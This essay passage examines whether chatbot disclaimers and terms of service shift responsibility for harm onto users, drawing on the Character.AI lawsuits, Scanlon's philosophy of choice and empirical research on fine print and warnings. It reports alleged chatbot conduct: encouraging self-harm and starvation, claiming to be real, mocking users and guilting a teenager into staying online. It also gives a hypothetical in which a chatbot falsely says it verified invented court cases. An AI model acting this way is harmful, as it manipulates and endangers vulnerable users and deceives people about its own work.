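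Coleman also lists what Character.AI allegedly never disclosed, including that its characters would tell users the characters were real and would encourage isolation and self-harm. He cites a journalist's test of an account with a stated age of 16. A warning appeared only after the chatbot had given harmful advice about eating, and the conversation continued. The company promised on its website that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others", and one of its founders said in 2023 that the product would be very helpful to people who were lonely or depressed. Anyone who believed these statements had little reason to think that "at your sole risk" referred to a serious danger.

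The unredacted filing adds examples from 2025, when the new disclaimer was already in place. According to The Straits Times, one chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and urged them to starve, and another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. In March 2025 a user complained to the help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive and mocked them as a mentally ill child, and the company allegedly replied with an automated message. Telling users that a chatbot is "not a real person" does not address these harms, because abusive messages can hurt someone who knows they come from a program.

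These are still allegations. The circumstances of the chats are unclear, and Kentucky alleges that some of the users were children but does not give everyone's age. After Coleman sued, the company said it would defend its technology and its "commitment to user safety" (WKMS, 2026). *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that a journalist tried to reproduce the behaviour in October and could not. That was one informal test after the company had changed its safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how the chatbots behaved in 2025.

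The company behind Character.AI is also in Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure in which a court supervises a company's reorganisation or sale. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that state attorneys general want minors and privacy protected before the company sells its data. Bankruptcy could leave an injured user with much of the cost even if a court threw out every clause in her contract.

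### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, which drew attention away from the panel's designers.

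Wongbandue similarly asked the system about its own state and got a wrong answer. OpenAI's pleading in the Raine case fits this view even better, because the company did blame the user, for misuse and for failing to heed warnings. Neither user could change the system's design.

The comparison with Elish's operators is inexact. They had training, pay and a duty to catch failures, and people blamed them partly because of that duty. A chatbot user has no such job, but the terms of service give her some of its duties without the training or pay. OpenAI's users, for example, agree to evaluate the output and accept responsibility for it.

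Shifting blame is also worse here than in the setting Elish wrote about, because the person blamed is the victim. If a company blames a plant operator for an accident, the injured neighbours may still have a claim against the company, but if it successfully blames an injured user, it reduces or defeats the only claim there is.

The comparison to a moral crumple zone does not prove that the blame is misplaced. A user can close the app, which gives her more control than a pilot has in mid-air, and the lawyers who filed invented citations could have checked them first. A critic who calls a user a moral crumple zone must first show that she could not realistically have prevented the harm. That is plausible for a suicidal boy or a confused old man, but not for most adults who act on a wrong answer about tax.

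### Replies in defence of notices

Defenders of notices can say that people grasp risks without reading contracts. A rider knows that a horse may throw her even if she hasn't read the stable's waiver, and most adults have heard that chatbots make things up. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that users understand nothing because they don't read the terms. But if a user learned about the risk from the news, she didn't learn it from the notice. She also can't work out from common sense that the terms contain a $100 cap, a one-year deadline or an arbitration clause, so the reply doesn't answer Radin's objection to those terms. And she may know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing that months of conversation with one might make her worse.

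Defenders also object that a few terrible cases do not show how most users fare. Character.AI has more than 20 million users a month, and lawyers and journalists naturally pick the worst outcomes. Browning cites a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which more than 63% said it had helped reduce loneliness and anxiety. These are self-reports, but they are still a serious argument against banning companion chatbots. They are a much weaker defence of a liability clause, which applies only after somebody is harmed. We cannot tell from the cases of Raine and Wongbandue how often chatbots hurt people, but the cases do show the kind of user a notice may not protect.

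The strongest reply seems to be that having no notice would be worse. Without any label, more people would take a chatbot for a person, and Julie Wongbandue may have recognised Billie as an AI partly because of the small letters "AI". Ben-Shahar and Schneider would ask whether lawmakers who require a label then feel excused from doing anything else, which is a fair worry but hardly a reason to remove the label. But this reply supports only notices that inform people. If a company dropped its liability clause, the ordinary law of contracts and accidents would apply, as it does between strangers who have signed nothing. Character.AI could keep "not a real person" on every page and remove "at your sole risk" without leaving its users less informed about the chatbot.

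## The view that a notice shifts responsibility only under conditions

Someone who accepts that a disclaimer can inform people still has to decide when it makes a later injury the user's own responsibility. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an influential account of when a warning does this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), building on his lectures *The Significance of Choice* (1988). He was writing about public policy and punishment, and his main example is about toxic waste.

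### Moving hazardous waste

Town officials have to remove hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes because it will otherwise seep into the water supply. Digging it up will release some chemicals that damage the lungs of anyone nearby who is sensitive to them. So the officials choose a remote new site, fence off both sites, post large signs, wet the waste down and move it in covered trucks when few people are around. They also warn residents to stay indoors, using newspapers, mailings, radio, television and trucks with loudspeakers.

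Some people breathe the chemicals anyway. One man never heard the warnings and went for his usual walk. One woman heard them but didn't take them seriously, and she sneaked past the guards and climbed the fence to watch. Scanlon stipulates that the officials did all that anyone could reasonably expect, so neither person has a valid complaint against them. But her case seems different from his, and Scanlon compares two explanations of the difference.

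On what Scanlon calls the forfeiture view, the woman gave up her right to complain when she knowingly went to the site. This is the *volenti* maxim again, and it applies even if she wasn't foolish. Scanlon imagines another woman who knows the danger, considers her age and health, and decides that a perfect day for her outdoor project is worth the risk. Her decision may be sensible, but on the forfeiture view she can't complain either.

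Scanlon prefers what he calls the value of choice account. People have good reasons to want a choice, often because they will pick something that suits them, but its value to them depends on the conditions under which they choose. A diner who can't read the menu may eat better if a friend orders. Nobody wants the opportunity to breathe toxic chemicals, so in this example a warning is valuable only because it makes injury less likely, as the fences and covered trucks do. The woman has no valid complaint because she had all these protections and could easily have stayed safe, not because she chose to climb the fence.

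Scanlon supports this with the example of a man who heard the warning, forgot it, and was exercising in his yard when the trucks went by. The man never decided to take a risk, but Scanlon holds him responsible too, because he had a good chance to avoid it. A person can also choose freely and still have a complaint if whoever set up the choice did too little for her. We know we sometimes choose badly, and Scanlon thinks it is reasonable to want some protection against our own mistakes.

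Scanlon gives an example close to the chatbot cases, which Alex Voorhoeve quotes in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*. He says it would be reasonable to reject a rule that binds a 14-year-old to a long-term contract he entered without an adult's guidance. Many 14-year-olds choose wisely, he says, but they are "so likely not to do so". Jane Doe's son was 15 when he allegedly accepted Character.AI's terms.

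### Clicking "Agree"

Scanlon later applied the account to online terms. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), he imagines someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on a software update and then wonders whether he has promised Bill Gates half his income for life. Scanlon thinks such a clause wouldn't bind him because nobody should have expected it, not because he didn't know about it. Someone who signs a climbing gym's waiver without reading it may still have given up his right to complain if he should reasonably have understood what he was signing. Whether a waiver counts also depends on how much the signer could lose, and on how much it would burden other people if such waivers did not count.

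Scanlon is writing about morality here, but Emmanuel Voyiakis's *Private Law and the Value of Choice* extends the idea to contracts and accidents. Scanlon's account is less generous to people who skip the terms than that of Radin, who treats ignorance as an absence of consent. An adult who never opened OpenAI's terms should still have expected a ban on illegal use, but it is much harder to argue that a 15-year-old should have expected a $100 cap on any claim for serious harm to him.

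### Warnings that fail some people

Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that Scanlon's account can't explain why it matters that the curious woman was warned. In Scanlon's story the warning only made her curious, so she would have been safer without it. Scanlon replies that the officials may go by what people in general have reason to want, and most people are safer when warned. But Voorhoeve points out that officials can often find out how a population responds to different warnings, and that governments use such findings when they put vivid images on cigarette packets. If officials can predict that a warning will attract someone to the danger, they can't count the warning as a benefit to that person. According to Peter Chau's *Commentary on "Responsibility for Health and the Value of Choice"* (2024), Andrew Williams raises a similar point in *Liberty, Liability,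 and Contractualism* (2006).

Voorhoeve also defends the forfeiture view against two of Scanlon's arguments. The case of the forgetful man is not a counterexample, because a defender of the view can say that people can lose a complaint through carelessness as well as by knowingly taking a risk. The case of the 14-year-old is not one either, because a defender can require an adult's experience and self-control before any choice counts.

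He rejects the forfeiture view for a different reason. Suppose a plain warning would reach everyone, but the curious woman would go to the site and develop severe emphysema. If the officials instead covered the excavation, she would have nothing to see and would stay at home, but they could no longer afford to warn everybody, and the uninformed walker would cough for a week. On the forfeiture view, they should choose the plain warning, since only the walker could complain. Voorhoeve thinks they should cover the excavation. He argues that people have a claim "to be placed in conditions in which they are disposed to ...", and that here this claim outweighs a week's cough.

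He instead judges an informed and capable person's opportunities by what she could achieve and by how likely she is to choose well. If nobody could reasonably expect her to choose differently, only the outcome counts.

Scanlon has since compared a warning to a vaccine, in an argument that Zofia Stemplowska describes and criticises in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*. A vaccine that works for 95% of people gives everyone some protection, provided nobody can know beforehand whom it will fail. Similarly, the officials can tell the curious woman that they reduced her risk, even though the warning did not work on her.

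Stemplowska replies that we can often know who will ignore a warning. She compares some cases to telling a two-year-old that the biscuit in the cupboard is poisoned. Even when we can't identify them, we may know that such people exist. In February 2010, after radio and television had warned of a tsunami, hundreds of people stood on Sydney's beaches to wait for it, and some swam towards it. A warning that attracts people to the danger is like a vaccine with a fatal side effect, and it is hard to claim that it protected the people it killed. Scanlon has a further reply, which distinguishes natural from artificially created chances, but Chau finds it "hard to grasp".

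The vaccine comparison works fairly well for a notice at sign-up, when the company can't know which users will become dependent on the chatbot, but some months later it may know. If the Raine family's allegations about the flagged messages are true, OpenAI was like a doctor who has test results showing that a patient's vaccine failed and does not call the patient.

### Four questions for a notice

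None of these philosophers proposed a test for chatbot notices. The following list draws on their arguments, but it is not a quotation from any of them:

1. Did the user know of this particular danger?
2. Could this user act on the knowledge?
3. Was there an acceptable alternative?
4. Had the company done what it reasonably could, without designing against its own notice?

On Scanlon's view, someone who read a plain warning of the danger and forgot it should count as having known about it. The walker never knew of the danger, so if the officials owe him nothing, that is because of the other precautions they took. A company whose user was similarly unaware should defend itself by pointing to what else it did to protect the user, since the notice didn't inform him.

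Whether a user can act on what she knows depends on her age, her state of mind and how strongly the product tempts her. People who hold the forfeiture view can agree about children, as Voorhoeve's defence of them shows. They are more likely to disagree about an adult who understands a danger and keeps going back to it.

The residents had an acceptable alternative, which was to spend a day indoors. If the officials had told them to abandon their homes, the warning would have excused much less. A chatbot user can usually close the app, but this is harder for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

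Whether a notice shifts responsibility also depends on the company's own conduct. In Scanlon's example, the officials built fences before relying on people to act sensibly. If they had posted the signs and then sold tickets to a viewing platform, the signs would have done little to shift responsibility. A company does something similar if it lets a chatbot character contradict the disclaimer. Courts consider a related question when they decide whether a product has a design defect.

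Unlike toxic waste, chatbots are something people want to use, which helps the companies' case. Scanlon thinks people value choices partly because choices express their tastes, and partly because losing a choice that others have can mark a person as incompetent. Both reasons apply to the lonely man of 40, and a company need not remove every risk to him. But no company has to build a character that discourages people from leaving, whereas the town had to move the waste.

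### A court paper and a companion chatbot

Suppose Dana, who runs a small flooring business, is suing a supplier without a lawyer. She asks a general-purpose chatbot to draft a court filing. She has seen a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes and that she should check important information. She files the draft without checking it. Three of the court decisions it cites do not exist, and the judge fines her $1,000.

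Dana is responsible for the fine. She knew the chatbot made mistakes, though she may not have known that a chatbot can invent a whole court decision, with a name and a date. A citation in a court paper is obviously worth checking. She was calm, had a week before the deadline, and could have searched for three names or left them out. The company could not tell that she was about to file without checking.

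Now suppose Dana asked before filing whether the cases were real, and the chatbot replied that it had found them all in a legal database. She should still have looked them up, and the judge could still fairly fine her. But the company's product led her to skip the check required by its notice, so the company should arguably bear part of the cost. In either version, the supplier's lawyer wasted a day looking for the cases, and the warning to Dana can't shift that loss to the supplier.

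Leo, another invented user, is 14. He enters a birth year that makes him 19 and starts talking to a companion chatbot that carries a disclaimer saying it is not a real person. Five months later he is staying up until two in the morning talking to it, has stopped seeing his friends and is failing at school. He often mentions his ninth-grade teachers. Whenever he tries to log off, the chatbot tells him how lonely it will be.

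The disclaimer shifts almost no responsibility to Leo. He knew that the character was software and that he was too young to use it, but he did not know that he might come to depend on it, because no notice mentioned this. Even if one had, a 14-year-old who was already attached would have struggled to act on it. In the first week he could have closed the app and lost little, but by the fifth month he would have been giving up what felt like his closest friend. The company had ignored months of evidence about his age and had built a character that made it harder for him to leave.

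His lie was wrong, and at first it gave the company some reason to treat him as an adult. But it misled the company only about his age and is no evidence that he accepted the risk of dependence. It also excuses the company less each time he mentions school.

Suppose the company had used proper age assurance and Leo had got past it with an older cousin's passport. Suppose also that nothing he typed revealed his age, and that the character didn't try to keep him talking when he said goodnight. The company would then have a much better defence, and it might have done enough, as the officials had for the walker. Leo would bear a loss that was mostly not his fault, which is hard on him, but there is a limit to what anyone must do to protect other people.

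In *Health Care and Responsibility* (2019), a lecture handout, Scanlon also separates blame from what others owe a person. Leo's parents can blame him for lying, but that doesn't reduce what the company owes him for how it designed the character. If his lie contributed to the harm, he and the company can share the loss. If his treatment costs $50,000 and his share is a tenth, the company would owe $45,000. Nobody could calculate the shares exactly, but a rough division seems fairer than making Leo pay everything because he lied about his birthday.

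Someone who has no complaint about being injured may still have a claim to help. Stemplowska notes that, on Scanlon's view, the curious woman might still be entitled to have her medical costs covered.

### Too vague, or too easy to meet on paper

Defenders of clear notices will object that a company can't plan around these conditions. Scanlon himself leaves "favorable conditions" vague in his lectures and expects people to specify them differently for different risks. A company has to decide today what to put on the screen, but may not learn whether it did enough until a jury decides years later. The objection is fair, but regulators could reduce the problem by specifying in advance which age checks are adequate and what a company must do after repeated signs of a crisis. Voorhoeve's officials also could rely on knowledge of how a population responds to warnings, without studying each resident.

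Privacy is a harder problem. A company can't tell whether a particular user can act on a warning unless it watches her closely, and if it is responsible only for what it knows, it has a reason not to look. Stemplowska's argument also covers what we "can come to know", which removes that reason but may lead companies to examine more of their users' private conversations.

People who distrust notices have the opposite worry, that companies will meet every condition only on paper. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) describes how this happens in American privacy law, where an organisation posts a notice of its practices and the law treats people as consenting if they keep doing business with it or fail to opt out. A chatbot company could likewise have users tick a box saying they understand they may become emotionally dependent, and link to a list of other activities as the acceptable alternative.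 Leo would still be awake at two in the morning after ticking the box.

*What Makes Personal Data Processing by Social Networking Services Permissible*, which applies a similar account to social networks, suggests an answer to this worry. It argues that regulators should stop trying to secure autonomous consent and instead ensure that users have options they will actually use to advance their own and common interests. A chatbot company that relies on a reminder would then have to show that people who saw it behaved differently, including those most likely to come to harm.

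## Who reads the terms of service, and what unread terms still do

People cannot act on a notice they never open, and they probably open the terms of service less than any other notice. Researchers have tested whether people read the terms by logging what shoppers do online and by putting absurd clauses into a contract to see who notices.

### How many people open the contract

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used records from American households that had let a research company log every web page they visited. The records covered January 2007 and included 45,091 visitors to the websites of 66 companies that sold or gave away software online. Each company posted its licence, the contract for using the software, on a page that shoppers could open but did not have to. Many people visit a software company's website just to look for a manual, so the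 researchers defined a shopper in several ways. The loosest definition included anyone who viewed two pages, and the strictest included only people who had started to pay.

Few shoppers looked at the licence, however "shopper" was defined. Under the loosest definition, 55 of 120,545 visits to sellers of paid software included looking at the licence for at least one second. The highest rate under any definition was 0.17%, or 6 of the 3,534 people who started to pay during the month. In the final version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) covered 90 companies and 48,154 monthly visitors, and again found that one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence.

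The 2009 sample left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" beside the contract, so it shows only how many people go looking for terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested how many read terms that are put in front of them. They asked 543 people to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network, supposedly to evaluate it before launch. A "quick join" button let people skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, under which NameDrop could share their data with employers and the National Security Agency, and would take their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed these clauses.

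The table compares the time people spent on these documents with the time they would have needed to read them at 250 words a minute, a normal adult reading speed. The lengths of the NameDrop documents come from IBTimes UK.

| Document | Words | Time needed | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average licence for paid software | 2,277 | 9 minutes | 29 seconds (median of those who opened it) |
| NameDrop terms of service | 4,316 | 17 minutes | 51 seconds (average) |
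| NameDrop privacy policy | 7,977 | 32 minutes | 73 seconds (average of those who did not skip it) |

At that speed, a typical visitor to the licence page could read about 5% of the licence, and the average NameDrop participant could read about 5% of the terms.

These results have limits. NameDrop's participants had little to lose, and some may have assumed that no court would take anyone's child. The browsing records are almost 20 years old. Other studies give higher figures. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a British research company, found estimates that between under 1% and about 20% of people open terms or privacy policies. Even at 20%, four in five users would have accepted a contract without seeing it. Bakos and colleagues also found that older and richer shoppers were more likely to open the licence, which gives no reason to expect 15-year-olds to open terms more often than those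 shoppers did.

Companies could get more people to read their terms. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), the Behavioural Insights Team's review of earlier experiments, reports that more people clicked to read the terms after being told that this "only takes five minutes". In laboratory tests, people also understood shorter and simpler terms better. At 250 words a minute, though, five minutes is only enough to read 1,250 words, about half the length of the average software licence.

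### Chatbot contracts

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for chatbot users. The paper *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) simply calls it "well known" that users tend not to read the terms. That is a reasonable guess, since people sign up for chatbots much as they do for anything else online.

A chatbot contract takes about four minutes to read for every thousand words, and it may be spread over several documents. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) studied the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025. The six services had 21 documents between them, even though the study counted a linked document only if the terms made it part of the contract.

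Their method also suggests how well a careful reader would understand the terms. Two researchers separately read each service's terms with a list of 59 questions, then compared answers. In 57 cases, one reported something the other had not, because one had missed it or the other had misread it. In another 29, they gave different answers. A colleague with experience of legal terms had to settle all 86. The researchers study such documents for a living and knew what they were looking for, so a user who carefully read every word would probably misunderstand more.

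She would also learn little about the product. Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six contracts clearly described the service's features or promised any level of quality. All six let the company change the service without notice.

Clicking "I agree" is very weak evidence that a user understood the terms, but good evidence that she had a chance to read them. Some defenders of notices think a company owes an adult only that chance.

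### Whether a few careful readers protect everyone else

Defenders of standard contracts answer these figures with an argument Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made in a 1979 article, that most customers don't need to read the terms as long as some do. If a company can't tell who reads, it must offer everyone the same contract. If enough readers would take their business elsewhere over a bad term, the company will drop that term for everyone. People who never read would benefit, just as a shopper who never compares prices benefits when others do.

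The share of customers who must read the contract before a better term is worth offering depends on what that term costs. Suppose each customer pays a price *p*, the better term costs the company *c* per customer, and a share *r* of potential customers read the contract and leave if the term is bad. Everyone else buys either way. Leaving aside other costs, the company earns *p* − *c* per potential customer with the better term and (1 − *r*)*p* with the worse one, so the better term pays only if *r* is at least *c*/*p*. If the better term costs a fifth of the price, for example, at least a fifth of potential customers must read the contract and be willing to leave over a bad term.

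Bakos and colleagues tried to estimate *c*/*p* using technical support as an example of a term that customers value. Across 520 products, a year of support was priced on average at 26% of the software's price. Allowing for some profit, they put the cost of support at about 20% of the software's price. By their estimate, the market would need 200 times as many readers as they found.

The result is similar for a Character.AI subscription, which costs about $120 a year. If two subscribers in a thousand read the terms, the threat of losing them would justify a better term only if it cost the company less than 24 cents per subscriber per year. Suppose, using an invented rate, that one subscriber in 100,000 suffered a million dollars' worth of harm each year. Removing the $100 cap on liability would then cost the company $10 per subscriber per year. For the threat of losing subscribers to justify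 that cost, about one in twelve would have to read the contract and be willing to leave over the cap.

Readers would also need a company that offered better terms. None of the six contracts that Pandit and colleagues studied promises quality, so reading more of them would not have helped a reader who wanted that promise. This doesn't prove that the market has failed, because customers might all prefer a cheap service without guarantees, which every company would then offer.

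People can learn about terms without opening them, so Bakos and colleagues also looked for signs of this on 25 popular consumer and technology sites. In one month, 11,657 shoppers visited at least one of the sites, but none of that activity concerned software licences. Users may be better informed now, since they can ask a chatbot to summarise a contract, and anyone who followed the Senate hearing could have heard Jane Doe describe the $100 cap.

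Reputation may also restrain companies when users do not read the terms, as Bakos and colleagues accept, though their data could not test this. Marotta-Wurgler's earlier study of 647 software licences found that almost all favoured the seller more than the ordinary law would, but not all were as harsh as the law allowed. Chatbot contracts also differ, for instance on whether ordinary users must cover the company's losses. However, reputation seems more likely to stop a company from adding an outrageous clause than to make it remove a dull one that all its competitors use.

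Schwartz himself later proposed another solution, with Ian Ayres, in *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*. They would drop the ideal that consumers should read everything. A company would first find out what its customers expect the contract to contain. It could then enforce a term worse than they expected only if it had put the term in a standard warning box, with the most important terms first. A $100 cap would probably have to go in the box. This would be a real improvement for an adult choosing between services, but it would do less for a teenager, who might read about the cap and still have no idea why he would ever sue a chatbot company.

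### How people judge someone who did not read

Hardly anyone reads the terms, but people seem only partly forgiving towards a customer who didn't. In *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, the legal scholar and psychologist Tess Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) describes experiments on how people judge consent to contracts like these. According to the abstract, reprinted in the blog post *What you don't negotiate can't hurt you?* (2014), most people think that agreeing to fine print means less than agreeing to negotiated terms, but would hold the consumer to both. She found that a poor signing process makes people doubt whether there is a contract, but hardly changes whom they blame for the loss.

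This matters for chatbot companies because people can likewise blame a user for not reading terms they don't think the user really agreed to. A juror might think that Jane Doe's son never really agreed to arbitration at 15, which helps the family, but also that he or his mother should have read what he was accepting, which helps the company.

Wilkinson-Ryan disputes many commentators' view that disclosure can't hurt, even if it may not help. She argues that a disclosure can leave people's decisions unchanged and still affect how they judge the harm afterwards. If she is right, a company that adds a clause nobody reads makes its customers look more careless without making them safer.

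*Justifying Bad Deals*, a law review article, gives two reasons people might defend terms that work against them. Believing that the system broadly works is comforting, especially for someone with little power to change it. People also attach special importance to consent, so a loss can seem fairer once somebody has agreed to it. These are predictions drawn from psychology, and they would explain why even other consumers side with the company.

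However, this research is about consumer transactions, where the loss is usually money. People may judge a bank customer who missed a fee more harshly than a child who came to harm while talking to a chatbot.

### Why a void clause can still stop a claim

Fine print also changes how consumers see their own position. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) describes four studies of how ordinary people respond to contracts that a seller obtained by fraud, for example by promising a customer that there are no extra fees and then having her sign a contract that includes some. The studies found that unread clauses weighed on people after they discovered the deception, whereas lawyers had tended to assume that such clauses would make no difference to them. In a later copy of the article, Furth-Matzkin (2025) reports that fine print discourages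 consumers from wanting to take legal action. People lose heart when they see the wording, and they are likely to blame themselves for not having read it.

*The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2020) likewise argues that the mere presence of fine print keeps people from making reasonable complaints about unfair deals.

Something similar could happen to a Character.AI user who trusted the company's assurances about safety and was then harmed. If she opened the terms for the first time and found that she had used the service at her "sole risk", she might well conclude that she had been foolish and had no case, even if a court would have refused to enforce the clause.

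Suppose a thousand people each have a good $5,000 claim against a company whose terms cap its liability at $100, and every court would hold the cap void. If 900 of them read the cap, believe it and give up, the company saves $4.5 million. Including the cap costs the company nothing, and the people who believe it never bring the cases that would show it to be void.

Consulting a lawyer helps only if the lawyer takes the case. A lawyer paid a third of the award would earn at most about $1,700 from a $5,000 claim, and would first have to argue about the cap and perhaps about arbitration. She may decline even if she is fairly sure of winning. So a clause that might not be enforceable can still defeat a small claim by making it more expensive to bring.

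Garcia, Doe and the Raines all sued despite the terms. They had suffered terrible losses and found lawyers willing to argue about the contract. The terms probably most deter people with smaller losses, such as someone who pays for months of therapy after leaving a companion chatbot. These people are also the least likely to appear in court records or the news, so nobody knows how many there are.

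### Blaming the company, the chatbot or the user

No experiment seems to have tested directly whether a warning shifts blame from an AI company to its user, though several studies come close. A direct test would mean describing the same harm to two groups of people, telling only one that the company had warned the user, and comparing whom they blamed.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two short cases involving an AI system and divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. Of the 190 people in this part of the analysis, 69 gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

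When the AI was removed, the company often did not take on all of its share of the blame. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of that share moved to the victim, the user or both. One participant had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the same participant gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell.

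Part of this is arithmetic, because everyone else's percentage rises if the AI's share disappears and the others keep their proportions. Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this and still found that the victim or user had gained more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 answers. The victim and the user were different people in their cases but are the same person in a case like Raine's, so blame that moves to either would count against him if jurors reason this way.

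In one case, a man with a kidney condition asks a fit friend for a weight-loss plan. The friend gets a diet from a chatbot, and it comes with a warning that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. The friend also suggests a weekly 24-hour fast. The man ignores the warning, fasts and ends up in hospital. When the AI was excluded, participants gave him 64% of the fault on average, although the researchers had aimed for about 50% when writing the case. One participant explained that the man had "ignored the warning".

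We can't tell whether the warning caused the extra 14 points, because no one read this case without it. The friend's fast caused the injury, and the chatbot's diet was safe. The warning was also far better than most, since it named the man's condition and came with the plan. A line saying that a chatbot can make mistakes might shift much less blame.

Other studies suggest people start out inclined to blame companies. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the developer for a bad outcome more than either the human or the AI. YouGov asked 18,000 people in 17 countries and regions who was most responsible for making sure a chatbot gives accurate information. According to Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests*, 54% named the company using the chatbot, 26% its developer and only 3%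 the customer. But answering a general question about accuracy is different from judging a particular person who did something careless.

Users of companion chatbots disagree about who is to blame for unpleasant conversations. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay on Character.AI, reports that some users blamed the platform, while others blamed the character's creator or themselves.

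Only one of these studies, *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which is about manipulative design in chatbots, records how a user thought a disclaimer affected blame. One participant thought the model and the company were both responsible, but added that the disclaimer "puts the company in a grey area". The researchers took such comments to mean that some people thought the company was trying to avoid blame and still partly excused it. That fits Wilkinson-Ryan's findings, but a few interviews can't show how common the reaction is.

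### Whether disclosure makes a company less careful

A notice might also affect the people who issue it, because someone who has warned you may feel entitled to take less care. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested a version of this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

Participants estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each had an adviser who had studied the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The second group's conflict of interest was disclosed to some of the people they advised but not to others.

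Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The people they advised discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their estimates averaged about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was hidden, and they earned less money as a result.

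Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects her advice to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that the other person has had fair warning, which makes exaggerating seem less wrong. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), they found a similar pattern in estimates of house prices, and evidence that people judge biased advice less harshly after a disclosure.

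Later experiments show that disclosure can make advisers behave better in some situations. In Sunita Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest did so more often if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure worked much better when the person receiving the advice could penalise the adviser.

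AI companies resemble these advisers only loosely. The advisers disclosed a motive for giving bad advice, whereas "ChatGPT can make mistakes" discloses that the product is unreliable. A comparable disclosure would be that the company earns more when users keep talking. The person who gave the warning also gave the advice, and so could feel excused by it. At a company, lawyers may write the notice while the engineers who train the model hardly think about it. The adviser also met a stranger only once, while OpenAI wants its customers to come back.

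Companies' actions don't settle the matter either. Character.AI rewrote its disclaimer in the same months that it announced other safety features, so the new notice did not replace all other precautions. But Garcia's lawsuit probably prompted both, and nobody can tell how much more the company would have done without the notice.

Church and Kuang's result suggests a more practical worry. A disclaimer leaves the user free to make the company pay for a harm, but a liability clause is meant to take away most of that power. If a $100 cap holds up in court, or merely discourages people from suing, careless decisions cost the company less, whether or not anyone there feels excused by a warning.

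## Whether warnings in the chat change what users believe and do

A disclaimer in the chat is more likely to protect a user than the terms of service are, because it is on screen while she uses the product. But it protects her only if it changes what she does, for example by prompting her to look up a dose before taking it. Psychologists spent decades studying how warnings on chemicals, machines and medicine bottles succeed or fail at changing behavior. More recently, several research groups have run experiments on chatbot disclaimers.

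### From the screen to the user's behaviour

Michael Wogalter, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and his colleagues developed a widely used model of warnings. As Mayhorn and Wogalter describe it in *Preface to the Special Issue*, a person has to notice the warning, keep looking long enough to take it in, understand and remember it, believe it, care enough to act, and then act. A person who fails at one stage doesn't reach the later ones.

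Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, advise on how to get people through these stages. A warning should stand out and appear close to the danger in time and place. In one study they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were working with. The text should have a signal word such as "danger", name the hazard, state what could happen, and tell the reader how to avoid it. It should be specific, so "severe lung injury can result" is better than "you could be injured".

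"ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" states a hazard and includes an instruction, but it has no signal word and doesn't mention consequences. The user has to work out which information is important and how to check it. The line always appears close to risky answers, such as advice about medicine, but it appears just as close to harmless ones, such as a limerick. Meta's notice to Thongbue Wongbandue failed at the first stage, because the chatbot's opening messages pushed it off the screen.

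Wogalter and colleagues allow a warning to leave out anything the reader can infer from the rest. OpenAI's warning about "mistakes" therefore doesn't need to spell out the consequences of ordinary errors, since most adults can guess what a wrong answer about tax might cost them. But this exception doesn't cover dependence on a chatbot, which readers couldn't infer from the word "mistakes".

The losses at each stage compound, as they do in Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument about disclosure. If, to use invented figures, 50% of users notice a disclaimer, 60% of those understand it, and 20% of those act on it, then 6% of all users change what they do (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2). Rewriting the disclaimer so that everyone who noticed it understood it would raise that share only to 10%.

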